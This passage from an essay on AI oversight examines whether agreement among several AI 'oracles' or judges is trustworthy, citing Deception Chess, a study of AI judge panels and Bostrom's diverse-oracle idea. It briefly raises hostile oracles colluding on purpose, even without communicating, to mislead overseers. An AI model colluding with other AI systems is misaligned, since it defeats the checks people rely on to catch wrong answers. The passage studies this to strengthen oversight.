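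Errors with a common cause are easy to find in practice. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, the honest adviser and both deceivers thought a queen move was good because all three had overlooked the same danger. Alex, the player they were advising, had been treating unanimous advice as a strong signal. He escaped the danger only because one deceiver argued against the move despite believing it was good. AI systems probably have more in common than three chess players do, since companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

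Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven AI judges and found that no way of combining their answers significantly improved accuracy, whatever the panel's size. Discussion could even spread mistakes. On panels of similar judges, the only judge to start with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge to start with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true on panels of different kinds of judges. Human groups did better, and a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Variety among judges seems to matter more than their number, which supports Bostrom's requirement that the oracles differ, though the slight differences he asks for may not be enough.

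Hostile oracles are a harder case, because they could agree on purpose, perhaps without even communicating.

People can at least measure ordinary shared errors by giving three oracles 1,000 questions with known answers and counting how often all three are wrong together. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, this should happen about once. If it happens 50 times, agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than it appears to be. As with tests of a single black box, a low count would be reassuring only for questions like those in the test.

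Disagreement between two oracles is more informative than agreement. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, even if they share flaws. People can then ask each oracle for the exact step where the other went wrong, and that step may be small enough to test.
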